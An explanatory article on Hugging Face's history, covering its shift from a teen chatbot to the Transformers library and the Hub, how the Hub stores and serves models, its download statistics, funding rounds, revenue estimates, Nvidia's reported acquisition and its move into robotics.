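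By early 2021, Delangue was reporting over a million installs a month, whereas the first million had taken about a year. Stars had more than doubled to 42,000, there were about 800 contributors, and he put the number of companies at over 5,000.

According to Delangue, researchers and companies attracted each other to the library. Researchers added their new models because people would use them there, and companies came because the library had those models, often within hours of their release. He admitted that "we don't understand all the mechanics of it yet". The chatbot had no such effect because each teenager had a private bot, so a new user did little for existing ones, except perhaps supply some training data.

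In 2026 the library is still where many people first try to run a new open-weight model. It held only one company's model in 2018, but Eric Hartford, who makes an open-weight model called Dolphin, has since described it to Forlini as "the gatekeeper for model releases". He was worried about what Nvidia might do with the library, so he had a reason to stress its power. If the library doesn't support a new model's design, people can still run the model with other code, but programs that load their models through Transformers won't work with it.

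### Was the chatbot a failure, and the library an accident?

People were still using the app in 2018, but it was far from Delangue's goal of leading the American market. At the rate the company had reported a year earlier, 50 messages per person, a million messages a day would come from only about 20,000 people. The app had no revenue, so it depended on investors' money.

In later interviews, none of the founders describes the app as a failure. Wolf said in 2026 that they "decided that it was more interesting to do something else". His explanation is believable, even though founders tend to remember their decisions kindly, because investors had just put in another $4 million and the company wasn't about to run out of money.

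Delangue gave a more strategic reason in 2021, saying that the worst position for a startup was to compete with the whole of science and open source. He had seen this at his first employer, Moodstocks, where a small team might have the best image-recognition system for a few days before one of a hundred laboratories overtook it. A chatbot company that depended on having the best language model would face the same problem, while a company that distributed everyone's models would benefit whenever a laboratory published a better one. This reasoning may be partly hindsight, as Delangue also said of the library's beginnings that "we didn't think much about it".

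Delangue's accounts differ on whether the company moved to open-source software by accident. In 2025 he described the BERT project as completely different from what the company had been doing, and praised a culture that let Wolf try it anyway. In 2021 he recalled Wolf's reaction to BERT as "we need it in PyTorch". The 2021 account fits the other evidence better. Wolf and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the library grew out of tools the company used internally, and that transformer models helped run its chatbot. Wolf's work that weekend was part of his normal job, but the number of other people who wanted the result was a surprise.

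### When did the chatbot end?

Eifling places the change of mission in late 2018, right after the response to BERT, but the company did not switch all at once. In March 2019 Delangue was a guest on a technology podcast, and the episode notes in Metacast's *Social AI with Hugging Face* (2019) still describe the company's products as social AIs that chit-chat, "talk sassy" and trade selfies with the user. The PyTorch code appears only as a link further down.

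According to Contrary Research, Chaumond says that BERT made the direction clear and that the company formally changed course in 2019. Wolf told Sharma that the founders saw the potential of concentrating on open source when it was time to raise their next round, which they announced that December. He says they had to persuade their early investors, but that this took little effort because the library was already popular.

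In the same 2026 interview, Wolf misremembered the app's intended users as people in their twenties and thirties, when the company had built it for teenagers. But the announcements from December 2019 support his account of the timing. Lux Capital's article is entirely about the library and doesn't mention the app, and VentureBeat wrote that Hugging Face "started as a chatbot company". The library didn't exist until November 2018, so Turing Post's funding timeline can't be right that the company was raising money for it as early as that May.

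The company had changed direction by December 2019, but it probably still had a chatbot two months earlier. In October 2019, Wolf and colleagues listed a chatbot called Talking Dog as a current use of their models. This may have been the old app under a new name or a successor to it. None of the founders gives a date for closing either one.

The founders considered a new name for the new business. Wolf joked that they could have called it "the serious open source company", but they kept the emoji name.

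They also kept some of the chatbot's silliness. One of their most popular demonstrations of the library, Write With Transformer, was a web page that suggested how to continue whatever the user had typed. Delangue said in 2021 that people had written the equivalent of 1,000 books with it.

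## How does the Hub work, and why is it called the GitHub of AI?

The Hub grew out of the command that loads a model by name. In 2019 the Transformers library contained a table that matched each short name, such as "bert-base-cased", to the web address where Hugging Face kept the weights. If a university trained a Japanese BERT, nobody could load it by a short name until someone added a line to the table and Hugging Face published a new version of the library. Researchers often left their models on their own computers or shared them through Google Drive links that later broke, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025), a history of the company's download software.

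At the end of 2019, Hugging Face began letting anyone open an account on its website and upload model files for others to download, as it announced in *New class Pipeline*, a set of release notes for its library. Two outside contributors tried it with a German BERT and a Japanese one. An uploaded model's name began with its owner's account, as in "cl-tohoku/bert-base-japanese", so the library could work out the address from the name alone. In mid-2020, Hugging Face deleted the library's table of model addresses, which the site had made obsolete.

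Wolf and colleagues reported that the site held 2,097 models from users by that July. Plotly, which makes data dashboards, had searched the site for a model that could summarise documents and used one it found without needing machine learning expertise.

### One model, from upload to use

Suppose the bakery's programmer has trained BERT to spot complaints and wants to share the model with other bakeries. The programmer opens an account called "corner-bakery" and creates a model repository called "corner-bakery/complaint-sorter".

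The repository tracks changes with Git, a free program that most programmers already use for code. The company moved its models to Git in November 2020, with one repository for each, because its Amazon storage handled old versions badly, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers* (2020).

Git handles large files poorly. Anyone who copies a repository normally downloads every past version of every file. That works for code, because a year of changes to a program might take up a few megabytes. But the smaller BERT's weights take up about 220 megabytes, so after ten rounds of retraining, a newcomer would have to download more than two gigabytes to get one model.

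The Hub avoided this with Git Large File Storage, or Git LFS, which puts a tiny text file called a pointer in place of the weights. The pointer contains the size of the real file and a fingerprint calculated from its contents. The download software uses the fingerprint to fetch the right file from a separate store. GitHub built Git LFS and released it in April 2015, according to GitHub's *Git Large File Storage v1.0* (2015).

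By August 2024 the separate store held 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes). Git itself held 7.3 terabytes, about 1,600 times less, including the settings and descriptions for 1.3 million models. Hugging Face (2024) published these figures when it bought XetHub, a Seattle startup with a better way of storing large files. In the same post, Chaumond wrote that the company had picked Git LFS in 2020 because it was fairly well known, and had always expected to replace it.

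With Git LFS, any change to a file meant uploading the whole file again, even if somebody had only added one row to a 10-gigabyte dataset. XetHub's system, Xet, cuts the file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, roughly 156,000 of them in this case, and uploads only those that aren't already stored. Xet chooses where to cut based on patterns in the data, so the cutting points move with the data and only the chunk or two around the new row change. If it cut at exactly every 64 kilobytes, a new row near the top would shift everything after it and change every later chunk.

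Xet helps the bakery less than it helps the owner of a growing dataset. Retraining usually changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly, so nearly every chunk of the March version would be new. Still, by October 2025 Hugging Face had moved the whole Hub, 77 petabytes in 6 million repositories, to Xet.

Next the programmer writes the model card, the page describing the model. It might explain that the model is for English emails, that all the training emails came from one shop, and that the model often gets sarcastic emails wrong. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018, when she worked at Google. She joined Hugging Face in 2021.

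Many models have no card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and found that 67% had one. Half of the cards were under about 240 words. When people adapted someone else's model, they tended to write a shorter card than the original's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A bakery choosing between two complaint sorters may therefore have little besides their names and download counts to compare.

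The programmer also picks a licence. Over 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive ones, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, change and resell the work. Because the complaint sorter started out as Google's BERT, the programmer's choice has to respect BERT's terms. BERT has an Apache licence, so the bakery has little to worry about, but Meta attaches more conditions to its Llama models. Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to have looser licences than the models they came from, sometimes in conflict with the original's terms, so the site evidently doesn't prevent such conflicts.

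Other users can comment on the model and propose changes. If a programmer at a second bakery notices that the labels "complaint" and "not a complaint" are swapped in the settings file, she can open a pull request, which is GitHub's term for a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. For text files like this one, the site can show which lines would change.

To use the model, the second bakery's programmer puts "corner-bakery/complaint-sorter" into the from_pretrained command. By default, the library looks for the latest version, so if the first bakery uploads worse weights, the second could start missing complaints. The programmer can prevent this by adding the identifying code of a specific saved version to the command, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains.

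Neither bakery's owner writes code, so the first programmer also makes a Space, a small web page that runs the model. An owner can paste in an email and see whether the model flags it. The Space runs on Hugging Face's computers, and its maker can upgrade it to a faster chip.

### Weights files that could run hidden code

People who trained models in PyTorch used to save the weights with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects from a program's memory. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which the computer carries out in order. Some instructions call functions. A harmless file might call one to create an empty list for the weights, but an attacker can write a file that calls the function for running system commands. Those commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before the model is used.

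This could give the attacker full control of the user's computer and bitcoins, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Security specialists had known about the problem for years, but many people in machine learning had not. It was especially serious for the Hub, where people load files uploaded by strangers. Hugging Face checked the files but could only flag suspicious ones.

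So the company created safetensors, a format with no instructions in it. The file starts with a short table of contents, and the rest is numbers. For the bakery's very first model, which had only three weights, the table would have one entry:

scores: 16-bit numbers, 3 of them, bytes 0 to 6

The six bytes after it would hold the scores for "refund", "stale" and "please". To load the file, a program reads the table and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker could change the scores, but the file has no place for a command.

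The table of contents also makes loading faster. When a large model is spread over several chips, each chip needs only part of the weights, and the computer can go straight to that part instead of reading the whole file. Safetensors cut the time to load BLOOM onto eight chips from ten minutes to 45 seconds, according to the library's page on Docs.rs.

Hugging Face then ordered a security audit together with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The security firm Trail of Bits found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. It did find that the library accepted polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, so one program might read harmless weights where another read something else. The developers fixed this. Safetensors later replaced pickle as the usual format for open-weight models, and in April 2026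 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, the organisation behind PyTorch, whose use of pickle had caused the problem.

The format protects the computer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is trustworthy. Somebody could train a complaint sorter to ignore every email about one supplier's flour, and its weights would still load safely.

### How fast has the Hub grown?

Counts of the Hub's models don't always include the same things. On 9 May 2022 SiliconANGLE (2022) reported more than 100,000 models, while Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Hugging Face*, an undated post from one of the company's investors, gives "more than 50,000 public models". If the two counts date from about the same time, the larger one may include private models. Hugging Face said in 2025 that including private repositories roughly doubled its totals, and the same may have been true in 2022. About a year after the SiliconANGLE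 report, Quartz's *Recently valued at $2 billion, Hugging Face is a platform* put the number at over 200,000.

| Date | Models on the Hub | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 2,097 from users | Wolf and colleagues |
| May 2022 | More than 100,000, perhaps half of them private | SiliconANGLE |
| Mid-2023 | Over 200,000 | Quartz |
| August 2024 | 1.3 million | Hugging Face |
| October 2025 | Over 2 million public | Hugging Face |
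| September 2026 | More than 3 million | Huang |

Between July 2020 and October 2025, the number of models doubled about every six months on average. Growth was slowing by the end of that period. The last two increases in the table, each of about 50%, took 14 and 11 months. The number of models is a poor measure of how much people use the site, because most models have hardly any users.

### Who makes the models people download?

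Downloads are a better measure, though automatic tests inflate them, just as they inflate the library's install count. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, use an old Meta model with 125 million weights in their tests, which adds to its downloads even though few people want it for anything else.

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. To rank countries and makers, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, reasoning that people usually want recent models. Four of the authors work at Hugging Face, which explains the team's access to internal records but also gives those four a stake in how the site looks.

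Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 that met the 200-download cutoff accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The 2,875 most downloaded, about one in 650 of all models, accounted for half.

Downloads on the Hub have shifted from companies' models towards those made by individuals. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it to generate images in particular styles. Companies' models fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

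The account lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, at 16.4%, followed by the Chinese company DeepSeek at 9.6%. lmstudio-community specialises in repackaging other people's models. A common method is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, so that 1.5137 might become 1.5. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. This usually lowers quality, but can make a model small enough to run on a laptop.

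| Where the models' makers are | Share of downloads, all years | Share, models from the year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no listed organisation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |

China passed the United States, but only by 1.3 percentage points, and more than half of recent downloads aren't assigned to any country in this table. Many of those are downloads of American or Chinese models that somebody else has repackaged. If lmstudio-community shrinks a DeepSeek model, downloads of that version count as international.

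China's lead looks much larger in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 mainstream language models and assigns each to the region where its maker is headquartered. From November 2023 to March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million.

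Lambert and Brand left out image generators and the small models that sort or search text, where American companies and hobbyists have had many of their successes. They also counted almost every request for a file, including repeats by the same user, which favours small models because automatic tests tend to use them. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Automatic tests don't fully explain the lead, since people also chose Qwen as the starting point for 69% of the new adapted models that month. Both studies show China overtaking the United States in 2025, although their totals can't be compared directly.

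The models that people download are mostly small. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, which take up roughly 800 megabytes. The average was 20.8 billion weights because a few very large models pulled it up.

### BigScience and BLOOM

Hugging Face has also organised researchers to build a model together. In 2021 it helped start BigScience, a year-long project on large multilingual models. By May 2022 more than a thousand scientists and 200 organisations were taking part, Delangue said in VentureBeat's *Fresh off 2B valuation machine learning platform Hugging Face*. He compared it to big physics collaborations, where no single university could pay for the equipment.

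The researchers trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris, and released it that July. BLOOM covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone with enough chips could download and run it, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, which was about the same size, was available only through OpenAI's paid service.

BLOOM was an organisational success, and it shows how a company with a small staff could take part in work that normally needed a very large one. However, the researchers released the model under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, so it isn't open source in the strict sense, which allows any use.

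### Where the nickname came from

In March 2021, Delangue said that his company wanted to become to machine learning what GitHub is to software engineering, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face triples investment in open source machine learning models*. The site already resembled GitHub. When the company moved to Git in November 2020, it told users that the new model pages "should look familiar", and GitHub users would have recognised the list of files and the history of changes.

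When Hugging Face announced $100 million in new funding on 9 May 2022, VentureBeat wrote that "many, including CEO Clement Delangue" called the company the "GitHub of machine learning". Delangue told the reporter he thought the analogy was accurate. Later that month, Metacast used the phrase in a podcast title, *Clement Delangue of Hugging Face on building the GitHub of machine learning* (2022).

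The shorter version had appeared by mid-2023, in the Quartz headline *A startup called Hugging Face is becoming the GitHub of AI*. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and general readers were more likely to know the term "AI" than "machine learning".

Delangue was using the GitHub comparison to describe an ambition more than a year before VentureBeat treated it as a common nickname, though someone else may have made it first. The comparison was useful for a company raising money, since investors knew GitHub well and Microsoft had bought it in 2018. Delangue also used it to make a more specific point in *SDS 564*, a SuperDataScience podcast interview, where he compared how each site's users attract more users.

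### How well does the comparison hold up?

Using the Hub is much like using GitHub. On both sites, programmers have public profiles, follow other people, mark favourite projects, report problems and send pull requests. Both sites host public projects for free and earn money from business customers.

Free hosting costs Hugging Face far more per project than it costs GitHub because the files are much bigger. GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 megabytes, and even the smallest SmolLM model takes up 270 megabytes. In August 2024, people were downloading 6 petabytes a day from the Hub, equal to half the size of all the large files it stored. One account, mradermacher, held 6.1 petabytes in 42,000 repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). The article's author, replying to a reader, described free public storage for the open-source community as a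 commitment.

The version history is less useful for weights than for code. On GitHub, a reviewer can see that someone changed "total above 1" to "total above 10" and realise that the bakery will now miss most complaints. If the programmer retrains BERT and causes the same problem, the history shows only that up to 110 million numbers in the weights file changed slightly. Nobody can find the mistake by reading those numbers, so the programmer has to run the model on test emails.

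Merging models is harder too. If one programmer improves the part of a program that reads emails and another improves the part that prints labels, Git can usually combine their work automatically because they edited different lines. But if two bakeries each retrain a copy of the same complaint sorter, one on emails about bread and the other on emails about cakes, both change nearly all the weights. The weight for "stale" might now be 1.5 in one model and 0.9 in the other, so Git can't merge them by taking separate edits from each.

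People do combine models, for instance by averaging their weights, which would give "stale" a score of 1.2. The merged model can be good at both jobs or worse than either, so its maker has to test it. Longpre and colleagues found that merged models made up 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023.

People collaborate on the Hub mostly by making new versions of other people's models. Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of these versions. One of IBM's Granite models had 18 direct descendants and 146 in all, counting versions made from other versions. On GitHub, a programmer who fixes a bug in a copy of someone's project can send the fix back, so that everyone who uses the original benefits. A bakery that makes Granite better at spotting complaints has no comparable way to improve IBM's model.

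The Hub also differs from GitHub in openness. Anyone can read public code on GitHub, even if it has no open-source licence. On the Hub, some owners make users accept conditions or share their details before downloading, as Meta does with Llama. In 2025, 31% of Hub downloads were of models with no documented licence, and about 10% were of models with an acceptable-use policy.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't count a model as open source unless its maker gives enough information about the training data, even if the licence is permissive. In the years up to 2022, 79% of downloads were of models whose makers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 40%. People are increasingly using the "GitHub of AI" to download finished models without the material needed to rebuild them.

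Hugging Face has also moved away from Git. Since June 2022 people have been able to upload models without installing Git, and in October 2025 the company removed the last Git-based tools from its download package. It now offers storage buckets, which keep no version history and are meant for temporary files, such as the half-trained weights a programmer saves in case the computer crashes.

For a visitor who doesn't program, the biggest difference from GitHub is that the Hub runs models. GitHub can run a programmer's automatic tests, but people mostly go there to get code to run elsewhere. On the Hub, the bakery's owner can try a complaint sorter in a Space without downloading anything. The programmer can also send emails to a model through Hugging Face, which passes them to an outside company with the right chips, such as Together AI or Groq. The bakery pays for each request.

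## Who funded Hugging Face, and how does it make money?

Hugging Face raised $395.2 million from investors between 2017 and 2023 while giving away most of what it built. In August 2026, its sales were running at about $150 million a year, mostly from businesses that pay for private storage, computing power and support.

### Six rounds of investment

In a funding round, a startup usually creates new shares and sells them to investors. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. In August 2023, for example, investors paid $235 million for shares in Hugging Face at a valuation of $4.5 billion, so they got about 5% of the company.

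| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | What the company said it was building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $1.2 million | None named | Not published | A fun AI friend |
| May 2018 | $4 million | A.Capital | Not published | "Social" AI, meaning the same chatbot |
| December 2019 | $15 million | Lux Capital | About $80 million (estimate) | Open-source software for language models |
| March 2021 | $40 million | Addition | About $440 million (estimate) | An open-source community for language models |
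| May 2022 | $100 million | Lux Capital | $2 billion | A platform for all of machine learning |
| August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures | $4.5 billion | The same platform, with more staff |
| Total | $395.2 million | | | |

The first amount comes from Delangue's launch post, and the others come from reports published at the time. These amounts are consistent with the published running totals. AlleyWatch reported a total of $20.2 million after the third round, Slator's *Hugging Face Raises USD 40m for Natural Language Processing Platform* reported $60 million after the fourth, and Delangue gave a total of $395 million in Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding* (2023).

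The two estimated valuations come from the data company Caplight, as reported in Access IPOs' *Hugging Face Stock*. Caplight puts the 2019 round at $19.7 million instead of $15 million, perhaps because some earlier investments converted into shares at that time.

The investors in the first two rounds were backing a consumer app. Ronny Conway, who led the 2018 round for A.Capital, had invested early in Instagram, and the basketball player Kevin Durant invested in both rounds. Delangue told AlleyWatch that investors in consumer technology expect very high growth, but he still got several offers.

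Lux Capital invested in Hugging Face in 2019 because it saw promise in the company's software library. Lux argued in its announcement that few professions deal with images but nearly all jobs involve text, so software for handling language could sell almost anywhere. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also invested.

By March 2021 Hugging Face had 30 employees and was making custom models for more than 100 clients, including Bloomberg and the chipmaker Qualcomm. In January and February it took in more cash than it spent, according to Slator.

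The 2022 round was a bet on the Hub, and the company raised the money in a week, VentureBeat reported. Its 2021 revenue was reportedly under $10 million (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation*, 2022), so the investors accepted a valuation of more than 200 times that year's sales. Lux Capital says in *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster* that it "pounced on the chance" to invest in a company with both commercial and social value.

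### Why did rival companies all buy shares?

The 2023 round included companies that compete with one another. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all sell chips that can run AI models, while Google, Amazon and IBM rent out computers, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) reported. Access IPOs also names Microsoft as an owner, but Microsoft isn't among the 40 or so investors listed in AlleyWatch's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face in $12.93B Deal* (2026).

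Each of these companies benefits if the models on the Hub run well on its own products, and each would have had reason to complain if Hugging Face favoured a competitor. Together they got only about 5% of the company in that round, so none of them could take control through it. This made Hugging Face's claim to be neutral easier to believe. The company reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026).

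Small shareholdings don't guarantee neutrality, though, because the big technology companies were also customers. In early 2024, Asplund's article for the research firm Sacra, *Hugging Face: the $70M/year anti-OpenAI*, attributed Hugging Face's growth mainly to consulting contracts with Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. A small company has a reason to please a customer that provides a large part of its revenue, whether or not that customer owns shares.

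The arrangement also couldn't prevent a sale to one of the rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) points out that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm will get some of Nvidia's money if the purchase goes through. The $235 million that the 2023 investors paid would become roughly $675 million.

### What do customers pay for?

The simplest product is a paid account, which costs an individual $9 a month. The price was the same in 2021, when the plan included up to five private models. According to the mid-2026 price list in the software directory Komo, the plan includes ten times the usual private storage and some credit for running models.

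Businesses pay a monthly fee for each user. If the bakery became a chain with three programmers, the Team plan, at $20 a person, would cost it $60 a month. The programmers could sign in with their work accounts, see a log of who did what, and choose which region of the world stores their files. The Enterprise plan starts at $50 a person and adds more security controls and guaranteed support.

The company also rents out computers by the hour. If the chain wants its complaint sorter running at all times, it can rent a basic machine for $0.033 an hour, or about $24 for a 30-day month. The most expensive machine listed, for very large models, costs $74 an hour, or about $53,000 a month, which is nearly as much as 6,000 individual subscribers pay.

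Hugging Face apparently makes nothing directly when it passes a customer's requests to an outside company such as Together AI. It charges that company's price with no markup, according to Sacra's *Hugging Face* (2026). The service may still help sell subscriptions, which include credit for it.

Large companies can pay for a private version of the Hub or for help from Hugging Face's engineers. Sacra reports that Amazon and Microsoft also pay referral fees when their cloud customers run models from the Hub. SiliconANGLE describes the private Hub and the computers Hugging Face rents out as the main source of revenue.

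Hugging Face had 10,000 paying customers in August 2023, according to the figure Delangue gave Bloomberg. State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Ate Hugging Face's Future. $13 Billion Is What's Left* (2026) puts the number at roughly 50,000 organisations in 2026. If the newer figure is right, about a quarter of the 200,000 companies Huang mentioned could be paying, or fewer if the 50,000 include universities and other institutions.

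State of AI also says the average organisation pays $667 a year, but this doesn't follow from its own numbers. Annual revenue of $100 million divided among 50,000 organisations is $2,000 each, or somewhat less after subtracting what individuals pay.

When Delangue announced the $100 million in June 2026, he said that 97% of users pay nothing and called this a deliberate trade-off. Even if the other 3% of the site's 18 million users, or 540,000 people, all had the $9-a-month plan, they would bring in only $58 million a year, so the company needs its larger customers.

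Free users are expensive to serve. The Hub held 77 petabytes of data in October 2025. At Hugging Face's prices of $8 to $18 per terabyte a month, a customer would pay between $7 million and $17 million a year to store that much. The company presumably pays less than it charges, but it also has to pay for downloads.

### How much money does it make?

Hugging Face is private and doesn't publish its accounts, so most of its revenue figures are outsiders' estimates. The exception is the $100 million figure for June 2026, which Delangue disclosed himself. Two months later, The Information (2026) reported that the figure had risen to $150 million.

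| When | Revenue per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under $10 million | Reported by SiliconANGLE |
| 2022 | About $15 million | Estimated; worked back from Asplund |
| End of 2023 | $35 million | Estimated by Sacra |
| End of 2024 | $53 million | Estimated by Sacra |
| End of 2025 | $81 million | Estimated by Sacra |
| June 2026 | $100 million | Disclosed by Delangue |
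| August 2026 | $150 million | Reported by The Information |

The figures from the end of 2023 onwards are annual rates based on recent sales, so the company didn't necessarily take in $81 million during 2025.

The revenue estimates for 2022 and 2023 are uncertain. Asplund originally put revenue at $70 million at the end of 2023, up 367% on the year before, which implies $15 million for 2022. Sacra has since halved the $70 million estimate to $35 million. The lower figure fits better with The Information's August 2023 report that the new valuation was more than 100 times annualised revenue. At a valuation of $4.5 billion, that means annualised revenue was below $45 million.

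GetLatka's *Hugging Face revenue, valuation & funding* (2026) still lists the old figure of $70 million for 2023 and attributes it to a press release. It also estimates $130 million for October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Delangue's announcement in June 2026 that the company had just passed $100 million. It lists only one of the six funding rounds.

Annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $150 million in two months, after growing by about half over the whole previous year. Annualised revenue is often one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so monthly sales may have risen from $8.3 million to $12.5 million. A single large order could account for much of the increase.

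Part of the jump may also come from a change in the measure used. The July interview *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) describes the $100 million as annual recurring revenue, which normally means subscriptions and other payments expected to continue. The Information's $150 million is annualised revenue, which can include one-off sales. Sacra treats the two as the same measure.

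Channel Insider's *Hugging Face Reportedly Fields Acquisition Interest at $13B* reports that Delangue said in July 2026 that the company was "close to profitability" and had only "recently started to touch the ..." it raised in 2023. For most of those three years, then, it must have covered its costs with sales and what remained of the $160 million it had raised earlier. It did not urgently need new money when Nvidia made its offer.

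### What does a price of 86 times revenue assume?

Nvidia's price can be compared with the company's sales and with its last valuation:

12.93 billion / 150 million ≈ 86

12.93 billion / 4.5 billion ≈ 2.9

Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue at the August rate. A buyer interested only in revenue would have to expect it to grow a great deal.

Suppose a software company is worth ten times its yearly revenue once its growth has slowed. To be worth $12.93 billion, Hugging Face would then need revenue of $1.29 billion, almost nine times the August figure. That would take about five years if sales grow by 53% a year, as Sacra estimates they did in 2025, or nearly ten years at 25%. Hugging Face would then be worth only what Nvidia had paid for it.

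The 2023 investors valued the company even more highly relative to sales, at 150 times the $30 million in annual revenue that Sacra estimated for that August. Sales have since grown fivefold, while the company's price has not quite tripled.

This comparison depends heavily on the revenue figure used. On 24 August 2026, State of AI divided a rumoured price of $13 billion by revenue of $100 million, got 130, and concluded that buyers valued the company's sales as highly as they had in 2023. The Information published the $150 million figure later that day. By 27 August, State of AI had reversed its conclusion in *Hugging Face Just Sold for a Lower Multiple Than It Raised At* (2026).

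The early investors have done very well. Caplight puts the share price at $0.60 in December 2019 and $25.25 in August 2023. If the number of shares has stayed about the same since then, Nvidia is paying around $72 per share, about 120 times what Lux Capital first paid.

Nvidia may not need Hugging Face's sales to grow that fast. *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying more for the company's position in open-source AI than for its current business. In the article, the analyst Dan Ives says the price reflects "scarcity", because there is no comparable company to buy. State of AI calculates that the price equals about 20 days of Nvidia's profit.

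### Fewer consultants and more robots

In February 2025 Hugging Face laid off about ten people, or 4% of its staff. *Hugging Face Lays Off 4% of Staff* (Palazzolo, 2025) says they came from the sales team, whereas Sacra says the company cut the jobs from its Expert Support Program, which sold engineers' help to businesses. Both may be describing the same people.

Sacra links the cut to a move away from one-off consulting. If an engineer spends a month improving a bank's model, Hugging Face earns one month's fee and must do another month of work to earn the next. Subscriptions renew with far less effort, and investors usually value subscription income more highly.

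Two months later the company entered a business with much less predictable income. On 14 April 2025 Hugging Face, which had never sold hardware, announced that it was buying Pollen Robotics, a startup in Bordeaux, for an undisclosed price. Pollen's two founders and about 20 employees joined Hugging Face, according to *AI company Hugging Face buys humanoid robot company Pollen Robotics* (Kahn, 2025). Pollen made Reachy 2, a $70,000 humanoid robot that researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon were using.

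Hugging Face had been working on robot software for about a year. In March 2024 it hired Remi Cadene, who had worked on Tesla's humanoid robot, and that May it released LeRobot, an open-source library for controlling robots. Wolf told Kahn that people should be able to inspect the software of a machine that can act in the physical world. He also wanted to make the robots much cheaper and eventually publish their designs so that anyone could print the parts.

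Wolf expected the first humanoid robots to "interact in a fun and interesting way" with the public rather than replace workers. The founders had wanted something similar from their chatbot, and the company's later robots fit that expectation. Reachy Mini, a small robot for consumers, starts at $299. In late August 2026 the company launched a robotic duck on rollerblades that picks things up with its beak, and sales passed $5 million in five days, according to SiliconANGLE. Pollen had raised only about $2.8 million from investors in the nine years before Hugging Face bought it.

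Annualised revenue can be misleading when it includes one-off purchases such as the robotic duck. Multiplying a month with $5 million of duck sales by twelve would add $60 million to the yearly figure, although most buyers will want only one. The duck launched in about the same week as the report of $150 million in revenue, so its sales probably don't explain that figure.

Robots also bring more data to the Hub, which had 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 a year later, more than in any other category, according to Sacra. Robots need this data because they can't learn to fold a shirt from text on the internet. Whoever stores it may gain the same position in robotics that the Hub has in language models, though it's far too early to tell whether robots will sell in large numbers.

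### Should the people who upload models get paid?

Investors and employees with shares stand to gain from the sale to Nvidia, but the people whose models attracted 18 million users do not. Eric Hartford, the maker of Dolphin, told Forlini it was unfortunate that Hugging Face "never found a way for us to monetize our creations". He added, "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich." Forlini's article includes no reply from Hugging Face.

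Hartford has a point, since a site for sharing models would be worth very little without models. But downloads are free, so there is no revenue from them to share. Uploaders choose to release their work for free, and in return they get free storage and a large audience. They can also charge for running the same model elsewhere.

A dollar per download was presumably a figure of speech, because Hugging Face could not have paid it. The mainstream language models that Lambert and Brand tracked had about 2 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. At a dollar each, Hugging Face would owe their makers more than 13 times its current annual revenue, and nearly half would go to Alibaba.

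It would also be hard to decide whom to pay. Hartford makes his Dolphin models by further training models that companies such as Meta and Mistral have released, so those companies could claim part of his dollar. Someone who shrinks Dolphin to fit on a laptop might want a share too. Paying per download would give people a reason to download their own models automatically.

Hugging Face could more easily share the money it earns from running models. If the bakery rents a computer from Hugging Face to run Dolphin, for example, a small part of the hourly fee could go to Hartford. Hugging Face would lose some income, and popular models would still earn most of the money, but the payments would come from customers who were already paying.

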